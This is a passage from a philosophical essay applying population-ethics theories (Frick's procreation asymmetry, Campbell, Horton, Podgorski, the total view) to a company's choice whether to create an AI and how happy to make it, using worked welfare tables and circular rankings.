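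Amy's case is easy, however, because her expected happiness is nearly 12,000 times her expected suffering of less than two days. For the company's design, the ratio is 72 to 5, or about 14 to 1. Pummer doesn't say how much happiness it takes to justify a given amount of suffering. If one unit of happiness could justify one unit of suffering, the company could build a design with a 60 per cent chance of misery, which seems reckless. If it took twenty units of happiness, the company couldn't build even the design with a 10 per cent chance of misery.

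The exchange rate also affects the choice between designs. Suppose the company can also build a safe design, which is certain to produce an AI with a welfare of 40. One simple way to combine Frick's reasons with Pummer's is to score each design by its expected happiness minus its expected suffering, with suffering multiplied by some weight. Under this rule, the company may build a design only if it scores above zero, and if it builds one, it must build the one with the highest score.

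| Weight on suffering | Risky design | Safe design | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 40 | Build nothing or the risky design |
| 10 | 22 | 40 | Build nothing or the safe design |
| 20 | −28 | 40 | Build nothing or the safe design |

If suffering has a weight of 10, the company could build the risky design if it were the only one available, but not if the safe one were available too. So the company can be required to choose the design with lower expected welfare when suffering gets extra weight.

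The reason the design might turn out badly also matters. If the company doesn't know how people will treat the AI, the same mind might flourish or suffer, and Frick's justification applies. But perhaps the company doesn't know what kind of mind its training will produce, and a miserable one could never have been happy. Frick discusses a human equivalent in which 999 of every 1,000 sperm would produce happy children, and the other would produce a child with a genetic condition that makes life not worth living. We can't tell that child that it had a 999 in 1,000 chance of a good life, because any happy child would have been somebody else. Whether two possible minds are the same one therefore matters here, although it didn't matter to Frick's choice between H and L.

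Frick's answer draws on Scanlon's contractualism, which permits an act if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. He weighs the miserable child's complaint, discounted by the tiny chance that such a child will exist, against the burden that a ban on having children would place on everyone who wants them. This argument applies poorly to the company. The chance of misery is 10 per cent, a hundred times higher than in his example, and nobody bears a burden if the company builds nothing. Even if building nothing lost the company money, its complaint would be much weaker than that of people who could never have a family.

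Suppose the company will run a million copies of the AI, each a separate mind. If their fates are independent, about 100,000 will be miserable. If they all share the same fate, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will be miserable and a 10 per cent chance that all will be. Frick judges a risk by each individual's prospects beforehand, which are the same in both cases. But when the fates are independent, the company knows that it will create many miserable minds, and it has to justify their suffering by the happiness of others. Pummer accepts that this is sometimes possible, and would press a button that created billions of very happy people and one slightly miserable one. The company's ratio is far worse, with about nine happy minds for every miserable one. Pummer also thinks that happiness justifies suffering less well when they occur in different lives than when they occur in the same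 life.

If all the copies would fare alike, the company can run one first and see how it does before running the rest, risking one miserable mind instead of a million. Some of the survey's respondents similarly opposed a moratorium because it would rule out gradual, low-stakes experiments with early digital minds. Such a trial helps only if the company can tell whether the first copy is miserable.

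## When the higher-welfare AI costs its users something

Making an AI happier will often leave somebody else worse off. Suppose a user relies on a simple program, which the company could leave in place (N) or replace with one of two AIs. L would spend all its computing time on the user's requests, while H would spend much of its time on things it enjoys and so serve the user slightly worse than the old program does.

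| Option | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| N | 40 | does not exist |
| L | 45 | 20 |
| H | 35 | 80 |

The verdicts below come from applying Frick's theory to these new numbers, on the assumption that a unit of welfare counts equally for the user and for an AI that is going to exist.

- Between N and L, the company should build L. The user gains 5, and the AI has a life worth living, which is also the best life it could have.
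- Between L and H, the company should build H. The AI gains 60 and the user loses 10.
- Between N and H, the company should build nothing. The user would lose 5, and the AI's happiness is no reason to create it.

So L beats N, H beats L, and N beats H. Each option is beaten by another because the user loses something in H. In the case with ten billion extra people, two of the outcomes were on a par, so the circle was not complete.

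Frick's two questions still give a definite answer. If the company builds an AI, it should build H. That leaves H or nothing, and the company should build nothing. With all three options available, the ranking is N, then H, then L.

L was therefore the right choice before the company's engineers discovered H, and leaving the old program in place would have been wrong because it would have left the user 5 worse off for no reason. After the discovery, leaving the old program in place is the only thing the company may do. The user then has 40 instead of 45, and no AI exists to benefit from the change.

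A small difference in the user's welfare can also determine whether any AI exists. If H left the user at 41, the company would have to build the AI with a welfare of 80, because H would then be better than N for the user and far better than L for the AI. If H left the user at 39, the company would have to build nothing.

### Objections that backfire

Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discusses a closely related problem, which arises when a theory forbids us to create people with good lives because their lives could have been better. In an example from Jacob Ross, you can create no one and leave Anne at a welfare level of 1, create Bob so that both have 10, or create Bob at 1,000 and reduce Anne to −2,000. If you had to minimise the total amount by which people fall short of their best possible lives, you would have to choose the first option, because Bob at 10 falls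 990 short.

That seems wrong, since Anne and Bob would both be glad about the second option. Bob could complain that he might have had 1,000, but the only acceptable way to avoid his complaint is not to create him. Joe Horton calls this a backfiring objection.

Frick's procedure handles Ross's case well. If Bob exists, he and Anne should have 10 each, because giving him 1,000 would take far too much from her. Anne is also better off with 10 than alone, so you should create Bob and give them 10 each. If the procedure goes wrong, it does so only when improving the new being's life would justify the loss to others if that being is created anyway, but would not justify it compared with never creating that being. H is an improvement of this kind.

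Abelard Podgorski, whom Campbell quotes, thinks that if we may create someone with a happy life, the chance to make that life even happier should never give them a complaint that makes it wrong to create them at all.

Rival theories give different answers to the company's choice. With only N and L available, all of them require L.

| Theory | What the company may do once H is available |
|---|---|
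| Frick's two questions | Build nothing |
| Meacham's rule | Build nothing |
| McDermott's theory | Build nothing |
| Horton's theory | Build nothing or H |
| Podgorski's theory | Build L or H |

Meacham's rule picks the outcome with the least total harm, which is 5 in N, 10 in H and 60 in L. The philosopher Michael McDermott proposed that you can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative is better for you and does less total harm. The AI can object to L by pointing to H, and the user can object to H by pointing to N. But the user can't object to N, because only L is better for the user, and L does the most harm. Campbell credits this theory with never requiring us to leave someone out of existence just because we could improve their good life. The company's choice seems to be a counterexample, at least as Campbell states the theory.

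Horton and Podgorski avoid the result by letting the AI's happiness count against the user's complaint about H. On Horton's theory, the user can't reasonably insist on N over H, because the combined welfare of the user and the AI is 115 in H and only 40 in N. The same is true of that pair on Podgorski's theory. The company then doesn't have to reject H, but both theories, unlike Frick's, let happiness help justify losses to existing people.

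### How little the AI's welfare would have to count

The simplest way to defend building L is to say that L beats both H and N. Then the ranking is no longer circular, and the company should build L whether or not H is available.

Moving from L to H lowers the user's welfare by 10 and raises the AI's by 60, so L is better only if the AI's welfare counts for less than a sixth as much as the user's. This threshold depends on the ratio of users to AIs. If seven users shared one AI and each lost 10, their total loss of 70 would exceed the AI's gain of 60, so L would be better even if the AI's welfare counted as much as theirs. If the company ran ten AIs for each user, L would be better only if an AI's welfare counted for less than a sixtieth as much as a user's.

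Frick allows that the reason to improve a life may weaken as the life gets better, but that doesn't help here, because the AI in L is worse off than the user. Even if we ignored all of the AI's welfare above 35, it would gain 15 in H, moving from 20 to 35, while the user would lose 10, moving from 45 to 35. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore prefer H even more strongly.

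Another possibility is to discount the AI's gain only when H and L are different minds. Parfit considered a Two-Tier View of this kind, on which replacing someone with a happier person matters, but less than making the same person happier. Francis, in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, argues that any such discount conflicts with other plausible claims. Applied to these numbers, the argument is:

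1. Suppose the discount makes L better than H.
2. H is exactly as good as an outcome in which the same user and the same AI swap welfare levels, so that the user has 80 and the AI has 35.
3. L is therefore better than the swapped outcome.

But the swapped outcome is clearly better than L, because the user has 80 instead of 45 and the AI that exists has 35 instead of 20.

The argument assumes that "better than" is transitive and doesn't depend on which options are available, so Frick could resist it. Someone who thinks the company owes more to the user could also reject the swap. This is a better defence of L, since people have special duties to customers, as they have to friends. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that developers have a duty to consider the welfare of AIs they create, and parents' special duties are to the children they create, not to other people who would benefit if the children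 were neglected.

Giving existing people absolute priority would be more extreme. Campbell tests this with a case that has the same structure as the company's choice. Josie could be alone at 100, have 101 while other people exist at 1, or have 99 while the same people exist at 99. Absolute priority requires the second option, in which the others lose 98 each so that Josie can avoid losing 2. Campbell finds this implausible even if there is only one other person. If we instead gave that person's welfare just under a sixth of the weight of Josie's, the gain of 98 would still outweigh her loss of 2. So a discount large enough to rescue L needn't favor the second option, though it would need some justification other than the wish to rescue L.

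### Whether H is really available

The company might say that it would never build H, so it should ignore H and choose between N and L. Pummer's view of rescue supports this to some extent, because on that view you may do the second-best thing if you aren't going to do the best.

But the company refuses H because N is better. If that refusal removed H from the options, L would beat N, and the company would build L. The AI could then complain that the company kept it at 20 when it could have had 80. The company couldn't reply that N made building H wrong, since it rejected N in favour of L.

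The same problem arises if we count an objection only when the alternative it appeals to is itself acceptable. N is then acceptable if and only if L isn't, L if and only if H isn't, and H if and only if N isn't. If N is acceptable, H isn't, so L is, so N isn't. If N isn't acceptable, H is, so L isn't, so N is. The three options therefore can't be consistently labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Horton avoids this contradiction only because he counts the AI's welfare when he judges the user's objection to H.

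A more promising view is that H isn't available if nobody has discovered it. Frick's account of "better" ranks the available outcomes but doesn't specify what makes an outcome available. If every design the company could in principle write down is available, L is almost always wrong, because some undiscovered design would be much better for the AI. If only known designs are available, the company can keep L permissible by remaining ignorant of better ones.

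### The incentive not to look

Suppose the company counts only known designs as available, and a research project has a 50 per cent chance of discovering H before the company builds anything. If the project fails, the company builds L and the user has 45. If it succeeds, the company builds nothing and the user has 40. The project therefore leaves the user 2.5 worse off on average, not counting the money spent on it.

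The project also does nothing for any AI. If it fails, the AI has a welfare of 20, as it would have had without the project, and if it succeeds, the company creates no AI. This is odd, because if you have a reason to make life go well for any AI you create, you also seem to have a reason to find out how. Yet a company that follows Frick's procedure would never use what it learned about H to make an AI happier.

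If the company already knows that the research project would succeed, cancelling it doesn't remove H from the company's options, because researching and then building H is a plan open to it from the start. This rules out deliberate ignorance as a way to avoid having that option, but not a general reluctance to investigate what might make AIs happier.

The result also depends on when the engineers find the improvement. Suppose the company has already built L when its engineers find a way to upgrade the same AI to a welfare of 80. The company can no longer choose never to create the AI, and its reason to benefit the AI no longer depends on whether it makes that choice. The AI would gain 60 and the user would lose 10, so the company should upgrade it. The user ends up with 35, less than if the company had never built an AI.

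With the same three designs, research before building leaves the user at 40 with no AI, and research after building leaves the user at 35 with an AI at 80. The discovery lowers the user's welfare by 5 in the first case and by 10 in the second. A company that cares mainly about its users therefore has a reason not to do the research in either case, and a user who foresees the upgrade has a reason to oppose building L.

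Bostrom and Shulman propose regulation partly because firms and governments that create digital minds for profit or power may lack the sympathy that parents normally have for their children. But if 20 is adequate, their rule about adequately good lives permits L and gives the company no reason to look for anything better.

The incentive is weaker if the company expects to find ways of improving the AI's life that take less from the user. A design that left the user at 44 and gave the AI 80 would be better than N for the user, so the company would build it, and the user would lose only 1 compared with L. Bostrom and Shulman suggest one way to reduce such losses. Developers who must restrict early AIs for safety could preserve the AIs' states and compensate them later. The company could similarly build L now and improve the AI's life once computing becomes cheaper, if the AI can survive being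 stored.

### Accepting the result

Frick could accept that the company should build nothing, and compare the company to a would-be parent who prefers mediocre parenting to childlessness, and childlessness to the hard work of good parenting. This parent ranks L above N and N above H, the same order that serves the user's interests. Most people would think that someone unwilling to do the hard work should stay childless, even though a mediocre parent's child might have a life worth living.

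This is a good reply because it shows that the result isn't limited to an artificial case. But the would-be parent gives up their own benefit, whereas the company's decision takes 5 from somebody else. That person may be willing for the company to build H instead of N if they could never have L otherwise.

L is also harder to call unjust than A+ was in the Mere Addition Paradox, where B would have removed the inequality. In L the AI has 25 less than the user, but in H it has 45 more, so H replaces one inequality with a larger one. The complaint against L has to be that the AI could have had much more if the user had slightly less, not that the user has more than the AI.

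The user's loss can also be large. H beats L only if the AI gains more than the user loses, so with these AI welfare levels, the user can lose almost 60 when the company builds nothing. Suppose the user would have 94 in L, 40 in N and 35 in H. H beats L because the AI gains 60 and the user loses 59. N beats H, so the company has to build nothing, which leaves the user 54 worse off than in L.

Campbell constructs an even harder case. Ella could be alone at −9, she and someone else could both have 1, or she could have −10 while the other person has 1,000. On Frick's procedure, with gains and losses weighed equally, the other person should have 1,000 if they exist, since they would gain 999 and Ella would lose 11. But Ella is better off alone than at −10, so you should choose the option in which she is alone at −9. This is very hard to accept, because her life would not be worth living, and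 you could have given her a good life by creating just one other person, who would also have a good life.

Campbell proves that the problem is general. The proof covers any theory on which an act is permissible if it makes nobody worse off than they could have been and creates nobody with a bad life. Any such theory must do at least one of the following in cases like Ella's, with enough extra people:

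- permit leaving her alone at −9
- require you to reduce her to −10, though this wouldn't be required if the middle option were unavailable
- permit the middle option however many people fall short of the better lives they could have had, and however far they fall short
- imply that every option is wrong

Campbell thinks that allowing unlimited shortfalls is the least bad of the four, and doubts that any theory respecting the procreation asymmetry can avoid them all. The corresponding choice for the company is to build L. Relieving Ella's misery seems a much stronger reason to accept the shortfall than raising a user from 40 to 45.

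### Counting happy lives as good

The circle disappears if the AI's happiness counts in favour of creating it. The total view ranks outcomes by their total welfare, so H (115) is better than L (65), which is better than N (40). On this view, the company should build H, or L if H is unavailable. Building H instead of L adds 50 to the total, so there is a moral reason to look for H, although the user loses 10 if the search succeeds.

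Broome's theory also removes the circle. If a single neutral level applies to the AI, H is always 50 better than L, and better than N if the neutral level is below 75. If the level is above 75, the company should build nothing. Discovering H can still rule out L, but never makes N better than L.

Rabinowicz's model is more permissive. If every threshold from 0 to 100 is acceptable, N is on a par with both L and H, so the company may build nothing or H. With only N and L available, it may choose either. The ranking is not circular, because L is no longer better than N, even though L is better for the user and the AI has a life worth living. Creating the AI cancels the user's gain of 5, which is the greediness that Frick hoped to avoid.

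A much smaller concession is also enough in this case. Frick mentions a weaker form of the procreation asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create happy people, but far less than we have to benefit people who already exist. The AI's welfare in H is 80 and the user loses 5 compared with N, so H beats N if happiness counts for more than a sixteenth of its full weight when the company decides whether to create the AI.

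But giving the AI's happiness partial weight only changes which cases produce a circle. Suppose happiness counts for a tenth as a reason to create the AI, and H would leave the user at 31. The AI's happiness is then worth 8, less than the 9 the user would lose, so N beats H. H still beats L, since the AI gains 60 and the user loses 14, and L still beats N, so the circle returns. Some circles of this kind remain possible as long as the AI's happiness counts for less before the company decides to create it than it does afterwards.

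The total view avoids them all, but it implies that the company should build H even if that would leave the user at −14, because the total of 66 would be slightly higher than in L. The user would go from a life worth living to one that isn't so that a being who would otherwise never have existed could be happy.

Digital minds could make such demands common. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be a powerful reason to favour the minds when energy is scarce. They point out that this challenge isn't confined to utilitarians, since once the minds exist, they could have strong claims to resources on most reasonable views. On Frick's theory, people can avoid those claims by not creating the minds, but on the total view that would itself be a great loss, and people would have to give up the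 energy for minds that didn't yet exist.
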